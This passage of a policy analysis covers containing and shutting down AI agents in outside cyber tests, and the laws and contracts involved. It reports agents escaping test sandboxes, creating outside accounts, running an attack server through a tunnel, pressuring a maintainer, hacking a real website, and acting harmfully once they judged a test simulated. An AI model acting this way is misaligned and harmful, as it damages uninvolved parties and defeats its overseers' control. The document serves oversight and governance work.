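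A developer that hosts the model could run a second monitor, but it usually can't tell a fictional company's address from a real one. The tester could solve this by giving the developer a list of permitted addresses before the test, which would reveal very little about the test questions. The developer could then pause the model when a command named any other address, until someone at the tester confirmed that the address was part of the test. An agent could still disguise an address, so the tester would still need its own network controls.

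### What testers and developers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and improve test design. By 1 October it had made all three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI calls this the first phase of the work.

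After the incident, AISI extended the fine-grained network controls it already used in other tests to its cyber ranges. Its staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. They also check that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. The new monitoring is meant to flag or block an action while the agent is still working, which addresses the three-day delay more directly than a faster response would.

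Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models for "several weeks" and resumed them by 31 August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Weak containment led to the pause, during which developers and governments learned less about the models that worried them most.

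On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how outsiders test its models. The review covers how to identify riskier tests, agree on their scope and decide on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also covers isolation, the handling of keys and passwords, monitoring, when to stop a test and how quickly to report an incident. These are sensible topics to cover whenever outsiders test a model, but the announcement set no standards. For example, if testers had been required to report within 24 hours, OpenAI would have received AISI's warning five days sooner.

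Irregular plans to have people read more of its agents' actions and has set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It wants to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the first check. It also proposes that testers and developers agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts.

On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance covers organisations that test AI for hacking skills or for use in cyber defence, especially where agents have tools, credentials or network access, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and access, and to limit its permissions. It says operators should be able to isolate systems or stop a test,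 and should rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

Most of this fits what went wrong in July. If AISI had listed the ways an agent could misuse an open connection, it might have restricted that connection. A rehearsed shutdown would probably have helped AISI less, because it already stopped its agents within an hour.

The advice to use short-lived credentials covers only part of the problem, because a tester can revoke the keys it gave an agent but not the accounts the agent has created elsewhere. After its incident, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind. For tests with internet access, the tester should log every account an agent opens and know whom to contact at the services the agent is most likely to use.

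### What a test loses without the internet

The simplest remedy is to cut agents off from the internet, but that can make a test less realistic. Real attackers go online to find tools and information. An agent that fails because it can't download a common program may look less dangerous than it is. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason, and that a test that is too unrealistic doesn't show how attackers could misuse a model.

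AISI's answer is to keep the parts of the internet a test needs and block the rest. It had originally opened the connection so that agents could download tools, which doesn't require the ability to send messages or create accounts. How much a closed test would lose depends on what an attacker would use the internet for:

| Use of the internet | Substitute in a closed test | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
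| Downloading tools | A local copy of public software | New or obscure tools |
| Looking things up | Saved web pages or a filtered search service | Recent information |
| Using outside servers and accounts | Imitation services inside the range | The obstacles that real services create |
| Deceiving people | Simulated people, played by staff or other models | The reactions of real people |

The first two substitutes lose little as long as the tester keeps them up to date. Leaving out the obstacles on real services can matter more, because an attack would then look easier than it is. Mythos 5, for example, needed an email address before it could publish its package, and it tried and failed to get a phone number to register one. A tester can add such checks to an imitation service, but has to know which ones matter.

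Deception is the hardest behavior to simulate in a closed test, and also the one testers can least justify testing on the real internet. The maintainer whom the agent pressured, for example, hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. Paid volunteers could play the maintainer in a closed test, though they might be more suspicious than they would be outside a test.

An accurate copy of a server is enough to test whether a model can break into that kind of server, but it may give the wrong answer about whether the model would attack a real organisation without permission. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results mean for the real world. Testing the models on real organisations to find out would be hard to justify.

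A tester could also measure how much internet access improves an agent's performance by running the same challenge with and without it, but this takes many runs. If agents succeed half the time offline and 70% of the time online, the tester needs about 93 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is about 186 runs for one challenge, compared with 122 in AISI's whole exercise. Many testers will therefore have to decide on internet access without good evidence of how much it helps.

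A local copy of common tools seems the best default for hacking tests. The service that supplies the tools needs as much protection as the rest of the sandbox, because OpenAI's models escaped through such a service. If a test needs the live internet, the tester can run fewer agents at a time and have someone watch them who can cut the connection.

Testers and developers also have to agree on who makes this decision. OpenAI's review covers requests for internet access, which suggests that developers will have a say. Their interest is legitimate, because their model may attack someone who has no part in the test. But if a developer refuses a request, the model can look less capable than it is, so the tester should be free to publish the refusal along with the test results.

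## Whether shutdown duties reach models that testers run

AISI contained its July incident within an hour of the alert because it controlled the machines the agents were using. OpenAI and Anthropic could have made their models stop answering, but they couldn't have switched off those machines. California's legislature tried in 2024 to require developers to be able to shut down their models, and the EU can now order a developer to withdraw one. Neither measure deals directly with models lent to testers, so who would have to act, and what they would have to shut down, depends on the exact wording.

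### Four things to stop

Stopping an agent takes more than stopping the model behind it. Someone has to refuse the agent's calls to the model and end the programs it has started. Someone also has to remove whatever the agent has left on other people's systems, and delete any copies of the weights or fine-tuned versions that the test produced. Who can do this depends on where the model runs:

| What must stop | Model at the developer, tools at the tester | Sealed environment | Weights at the tester |
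|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | The developer or the tester | The host, or the developer if both sides agreed on a cut-off | The tester |
| The agent's programs | The tester | The host | The tester |
| Accounts, servers and code left elsewhere | The companies that run those systems, usually after the tester asks | The same, if the agent could get out at all | The same |
| Copies and fine-tuned versions | The developer | The host ends the running copy, and the developer withholds the key to the stored one | The tester, and the developer can't check |

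If the tester rents its machines, the cloud company that owns them can also stop anything running there.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions during AISI's test show why a developer can't carry out every part of a shutdown alone. According to OpenAI, the agent exposed its server of attack code through a tunnel, an outside service that makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. If OpenAI had cancelled AISI's key then, the agent would have stopped issuing commands. But the server and tunnel could run without a model, so they would have stayed up until AISI ended the evaluation. The agent also had accounts with tunnelling and domain-name companies, on systems that neither OpenAI nor AISI controlled.

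The test also involved models from several developers, and only AISI could stop every agent at once. The access token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up from another developer's agent would have kept working even if that developer had cut off its own model.

In a shutdown, disconnecting the network before cutting off the model protects outsiders immediately and keeps the agent's files for investigators. If the developer cuts off the model first, a half-finished attack program may keep running with nothing directing it.

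### The shutdown duty that California vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping training, the model if the developer controlled it, and all "covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

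The bill exempted "reasonable evaluation" from some of its duties, including the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the shutdown duty had no such exemption, so a developer would have needed to be able to shut the model down before the first outside test began.

When the developer hosts the model, it clearly controls the model and would have had to be able to stop it from answering testers. The duty wouldn't have covered the agent's programs on the tester's machines or the accounts it had opened elsewhere, because these aren't copies of the model. A developer could therefore have complied fully while a tunnel and a server full of attack code stayed online.

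When the tester holds the weights, whether the shutdown duty applies depends on the meaning of "controlled", which the bill doesn't define. If control means the practical ability to stop a copy, the duty is circular, because developers need only be able to stop what they can already stop. If a contractual right to demand the copy back is enough, a developer that keeps this right must find a way to enforce it, while one that gives it up has no duty. Limiting the duty to controlled copies makes sense for published weights, which no developer can shut down, but for lent weights it would have given developers a reason to keep less control.

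Whether a developer can shut down a model in a sealed environment depends on who hosts the enclave. A developer that hosts it can switch it off. If somebody else does, the developer can withhold the key to prevent the next session, but this doesn't end the current one, so it is hard to call it a prompt shutdown. To stop a session already running, the developer would probably need to have agreed in advance on a cut-off inside the enclave.

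SB 1047's shutdown duty might not have reached versions that testers fine-tuned. The bill's list of derivatives includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and a tester's training run might cost a few thousand dollars. On a literal reading, a tester's version would count only if it fitted another entry on the list, such as a copy combined with other software. But thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for versions that others fine-tune for less than $10 million. A court might have read the list more broadly, since otherwise a little cheap training could have removed a model from the shutdown duty.

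The safety protocol that every developer had to write may have been the bill's best way to cover a tester's copy of the model. The protocol had to make compliance a condition for anyone to "train, operate, possess, and provide external access to" the model, and to describe when the developer would enact a full shutdown. A developer could therefore have required testers to stop running the model on request as a condition of holding the weights, but the bill didn't require developers to do so.

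### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* mentions only training, but the bill as passed also covers models that are already running.

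This clause avoids the problem of control, because the operator can cut the power no matter who owns the model. But its threshold is based on the computing power needed to train a model, and running one takes far less. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on about 13 GPUs, which would take about 240 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each. A tester could therefore run one of the most capable models in the world on a rented system without triggering the cluster duty.

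Another reason the clause might not have covered government testers is that the California Legislature defined the "person" who runs a cluster by listing companies, individuals and other nongovernmental bodies. That list doesn't seem to include a government institute with its own cluster. The developer's duties also didn't apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, which could have mattered for CAISI's tests in classified environments.

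### What the later state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed that California needed safety protocols but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. The passage doesn't mention the shutdown duty.

SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, nearly included a weaker version. In July 2025 the committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control" during a critical incident. It stressed that the proposal wouldn't require them to have this ability. The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't require the disclosure.

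Large developers must instead publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover their use of outside assessors, their response to critical incidents, and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The requirement to protect weights should apply to a copy lent to a tester before release. The law lets the developer decide how to protect that copy, and doesn't address whether the developer could stop it from running.

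New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same structure. Pozza, Scott and White record that the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two, so a gap in one state's law tends to appear in all three.

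Under all three laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to evaluate it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also exempts research. A developer can therefore lend a model to testers, with or without safeguards, before publishing the report that must accompany a public release. This is sensible, because otherwise the developer would have to report on its tests before it could run them, but it also means that lending the model triggers no new legal checks.

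The main differences are as follows:

| Law | Must developers be able to shut a model down? | Other main duties | Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, for models and derivatives they control | Safety protocol, risk assessment, audits | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | No | Published framework, release reports | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Published framework, release reports | 72 hours |
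| Illinois SB 315 | No | Release reports; framework and yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | No general duty for general-purpose models, but the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall | Risk assessment, security | "Without undue delay" |

New York could still bring back the disclosure that California dropped. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new state office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask developers whether they can stop models they have lent to testers. It probably couldn't require them to have that ability, because its power covers reporting and publication.

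### Whether an incident at a tester counts

In all three states, developers must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" their frontier models. A model is still the developer's when a tester runs it, so an incident at a tester can count. Few such incidents would, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow.

An incident qualifies if a loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, causes death or bodily injury. It also qualifies if a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

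None of the known events at AISI or Irregular seems to meet this definition. They injured nobody, and the people AISI's agents deceived were strangers and a software maintainer, not staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. An agent that hid its actions from the tester's monitoring wouldn't meet it, because the definition covers only the developer's monitoring. If someone posted a tester's copy of a leading model online, as happened with LLaMA, the developer wouldn't have to report the leak under this definition unless it led to an injury.

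Earlier drafts of both bills would have covered more incidents. The July 2025 version of SB 53, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, treated any unauthorised access to weights as a critical incident, along with any loss of control that damaged someone's property rights. The break-in at the real website that Irregular's agents mistook for a fictional company might have qualified. Willkie (2025) describes an early version of the RAISE Act that included incidents giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An agent's attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project could well have met that standard.

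The wider definitions would also have covered many minor events, and an agency with few staff could miss the serious ones among them. But a separate category for agents that attack real systems during tests would cover few events. Developers and testers disclosed only a handful of such cases in 2026, after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts.

Even with a wide definition, a developer's deadline would depend on when testers tell it about an incident, because testers have no duty to report under any of these laws. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. OpenAI heard about the AISI incident six days after AISI stopped the agents. If the law had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI could have reported it nine days after the agents were stopped and still met the deadline.

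A tester that doesn't want to wait can report an incident itself. All three laws let members of the public use the same reporting channel as developers, though a tester should first check whether its confidentiality agreement allows it to report.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

In the EU, by contrast, Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act allow the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

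The Act requires that people who oversee "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. It has no equivalent rule for the developers of general-purpose models, so the Commission might order a recall and only then learn that the developer can't carry it out.

It is also unclear whether an order would cover testers. The Act's market rules concern models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and a nonprofit that borrows a model to look for dangers isn't obviously part of a market. This hardly matters when the developer hosts the model, because it can cut off the tester along with its customers. If the tester holds the weights, the developer may only be able to ask it to comply. A tester outside the EU could refuse unless bound by its contract or its own country's law.

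### The research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations in the summer. The EU may now have to decide whether the exemption covers those incidents.

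Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described such requests in a speech on 14 October without naming the companies. The requests she described covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

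On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. Opening proceedings wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law.

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that the exemption puts both sets of incidents outside the Act because they happened during tests. People familiar with the investigation suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this approach some support, since it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

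The research exemption also covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't clearly apply if the model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place. The developer might argue that it had never sold the version with its safeguards off. If the Commission accepted that argument, the most dangerous versions of a model would be regulated less than the version on sale.

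The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody intended the agents in Irregular's environments to attack real companies, so this exclusion doesn't seem to apply, even though the agents reached the internet. The argument about risk assessment therefore looks stronger than one based on real-world testing. Even so, the incidents took place before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, which may give the companies another defence.

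The case against Anthropic matters more for outside testing than the one against OpenAI, because Anthropic's models got out through environments that Irregular had supplied, while OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the Commission finds that Anthropic should have checked those environments, developers will have a strong reason to demand more control over testers' machines. The reported inquiries don't include the incident at AISI, the British government body that ran the test.

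### When a promise becomes binding

Under the state laws, a large developer can create a shutdown duty for itself by promising in its published framework that it can stop models it has lent to testers. The promise would be enforceable because each law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In New York and Illinois, a developer that doesn't comply can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, an independent auditor will also check compliance each year from 2028.

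A developer's promise that "we can shut down any model under our control" would have the same gap as SB 1047. A more useful promise would be that the developer can end any tester's hosted access within ten minutes and will lend weights only to testers who can shut the model down within an hour. An auditor could check both parts. The developer could still weaken the promise later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

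OpenAI's review of outside testing, announced in August, covers "stop conditions", which define when a test must end, such as when an agent contacts a real company. These conditions don't specify who must end the test or what has to stop, so OpenAI could set strict ones and still depend on a tester who is asleep when one is met.

Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, makes the organisation that runs the test responsible for shutdown. This is a better arrangement because it covers the agent's programs, which a developer hosting the model can't reach. The guidance isn't binding, and its main recommendations don't mention copies of the weights.

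### What a contract can add

For now, a contract is the most practical way to fill these gaps, because it can name a person for each task and apply to a tester in any country. It could cover the four things to stop like this:

| What must stop | A possible clause | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | Named staff on both sides can order a stop at any hour, and the developer cuts access within ten minutes | An unannounced drill at night |
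| The agent's programs | The tester cuts the network first and then ends the programs, within 30 minutes of a request | A harmless program that sends a signal every minute |
| Things left elsewhere | The tester lists every outside account and starts removing them the same day | A comparison with the network records |
| Copies and fine-tuned versions | Whoever holds them blocks their use at once and deletes them on an agreed date | A list of machines and backups, with a right to inspect them |

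The signal lets the developer easily time a shutdown drill. Before the real test, the tester starts a program that contacts the developer's server once a minute. The developer then orders a stop without warning. If 12 more signals arrive, the stop took about 12 minutes. Running the drill at 3 a.m. would show whether anyone answers the phone at night, when agents are often running.

Testers and developers should have to notify each other quickly. If testers had to report an agent's unauthorised actions within 24 hours of discovering them, a developer with a 72-hour legal deadline would report within four days of the discovery, compared with nine days in the AISI example. The developer should also have to warn other testers using the same version of the model. Neither side should have to finish its investigation before giving notice. The first message could name just the model, the time and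 the systems affected.

Deletion is harder to prove, because a tester can show that it deleted a file but not that nobody copied the file first. The contract therefore has to limit copying from the start, for example by keeping the weights encrypted on a short list of machines and logging every transfer. An Illinois law offers a useful example. It lets a developer stop auditors from copying, keeping or removing materials, and require them to work on its premises. Those auditors check legal compliance and might never run a model, but the same limits would suit testers who need to examine weights.

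If the tester rents its machines, the cloud company could sign too, promising to cut the machines' network connection if the tester, or the developer in an emergency, asked it to. This would work like SB 1047's duty on clusters, but without the size threshold that would have excluded most testers. The cloud company would need a way to confirm who was asking, because otherwise someone could disrupt a month-long test by emailing a fake request.

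A contract between a developer and a tester doesn't bind anyone else. If the tester promises that a GitHub account will be deleted, GitHub has no obligation to delete it. Suing the tester for breaking a promise takes months and may be impractical if the tester is a foreign government's institute. Because a lawsuit can't recover a leaked model, a developer that doubts whether a tester would obey a stop request should keep the weights and offer hosted access.

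A contract also may not settle who pays for the damage. California's SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to its model. The New York State Senate, by contrast, preserved a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A small tester in New York therefore has reason to look closely at any clause that makes it responsible for whatever the agent does, especially if the developer chose the settings.

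### Stopping an unwelcome test

A developer could use a stop clause to cut off its critics, just as it could cancel their access keys. It could hide that motive, because almost any test of a dangerous ability produces something that looks alarming enough to justify a pause. A legal shutdown duty might give the developer a better excuse, since it could claim that the law required the pause.

This objection is more serious when the tester runs the model than when the developer hosts it. With hosted access, the developer can already cancel the tester's key, and a written list of stop conditions limits when it may do so. If the tester holds the weights, a promise to stop on request gives the developer a power it didn't have before. The tester then has more reason to insist that the developer give grounds for any request and that an independent reviewer can overrule it.

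SB 1047 partly addressed the risk that a developer would use its shutdown duty as a pretext for stopping a test. Developers would have had to describe in detail when they would enact a full shutdown, and to publish that protocol with only limited redactions. Outsiders might then have noticed if a developer stopped a test for a reason it hadn't listed. The bill also required only that developers be able to shut a model down and left the decision to them, so a developer would have had weak grounds for claiming that the law forced it to stop a test.

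Lawmakers later removed other protections. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish how much access outside assessors had before release, and any limits on the assessment or on what assessors could disclose. The enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that stopped a test after two days could perhaps meet that requirement with one vague sentence. But the developer couldn't safely claim that the tester had found no danger, because the law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

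Testers have also lost a possible way to complain. SB 1047's whistleblower protections would have covered employees, and also contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed the risk of critical harm. Some outside testers would have qualified, and could have told California's Attorney General that a developer had stopped a test to hide a result. Illinois's protections cover only employees.

A contract can restore some of this by treating the safety of the test separately from its findings. An emergency stop has to halt the agent and protect outsiders, but it doesn't require the tester to hand over its transcripts or destroy its results. The tester should be able to keep both securely until any dispute is over, and to publish that the developer stopped the test. Fine-tuned versions of the model can be kept locked for the same period, unless the reviewer agrees they are too dangerous to keep.

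The developer's stop should also expire. The rule suggested earlier for paused keys, which restores access after two working days unless a reviewer agrees with the developer, would work for most hosted tests. It is less suitable after a real attack, when the tester may need weeks to repair its sandbox. The reviewer could then set a condition for restarting, such as a successful drill, so that the test can resume without relying on the developer's goodwill once the tester has fixed the problem.
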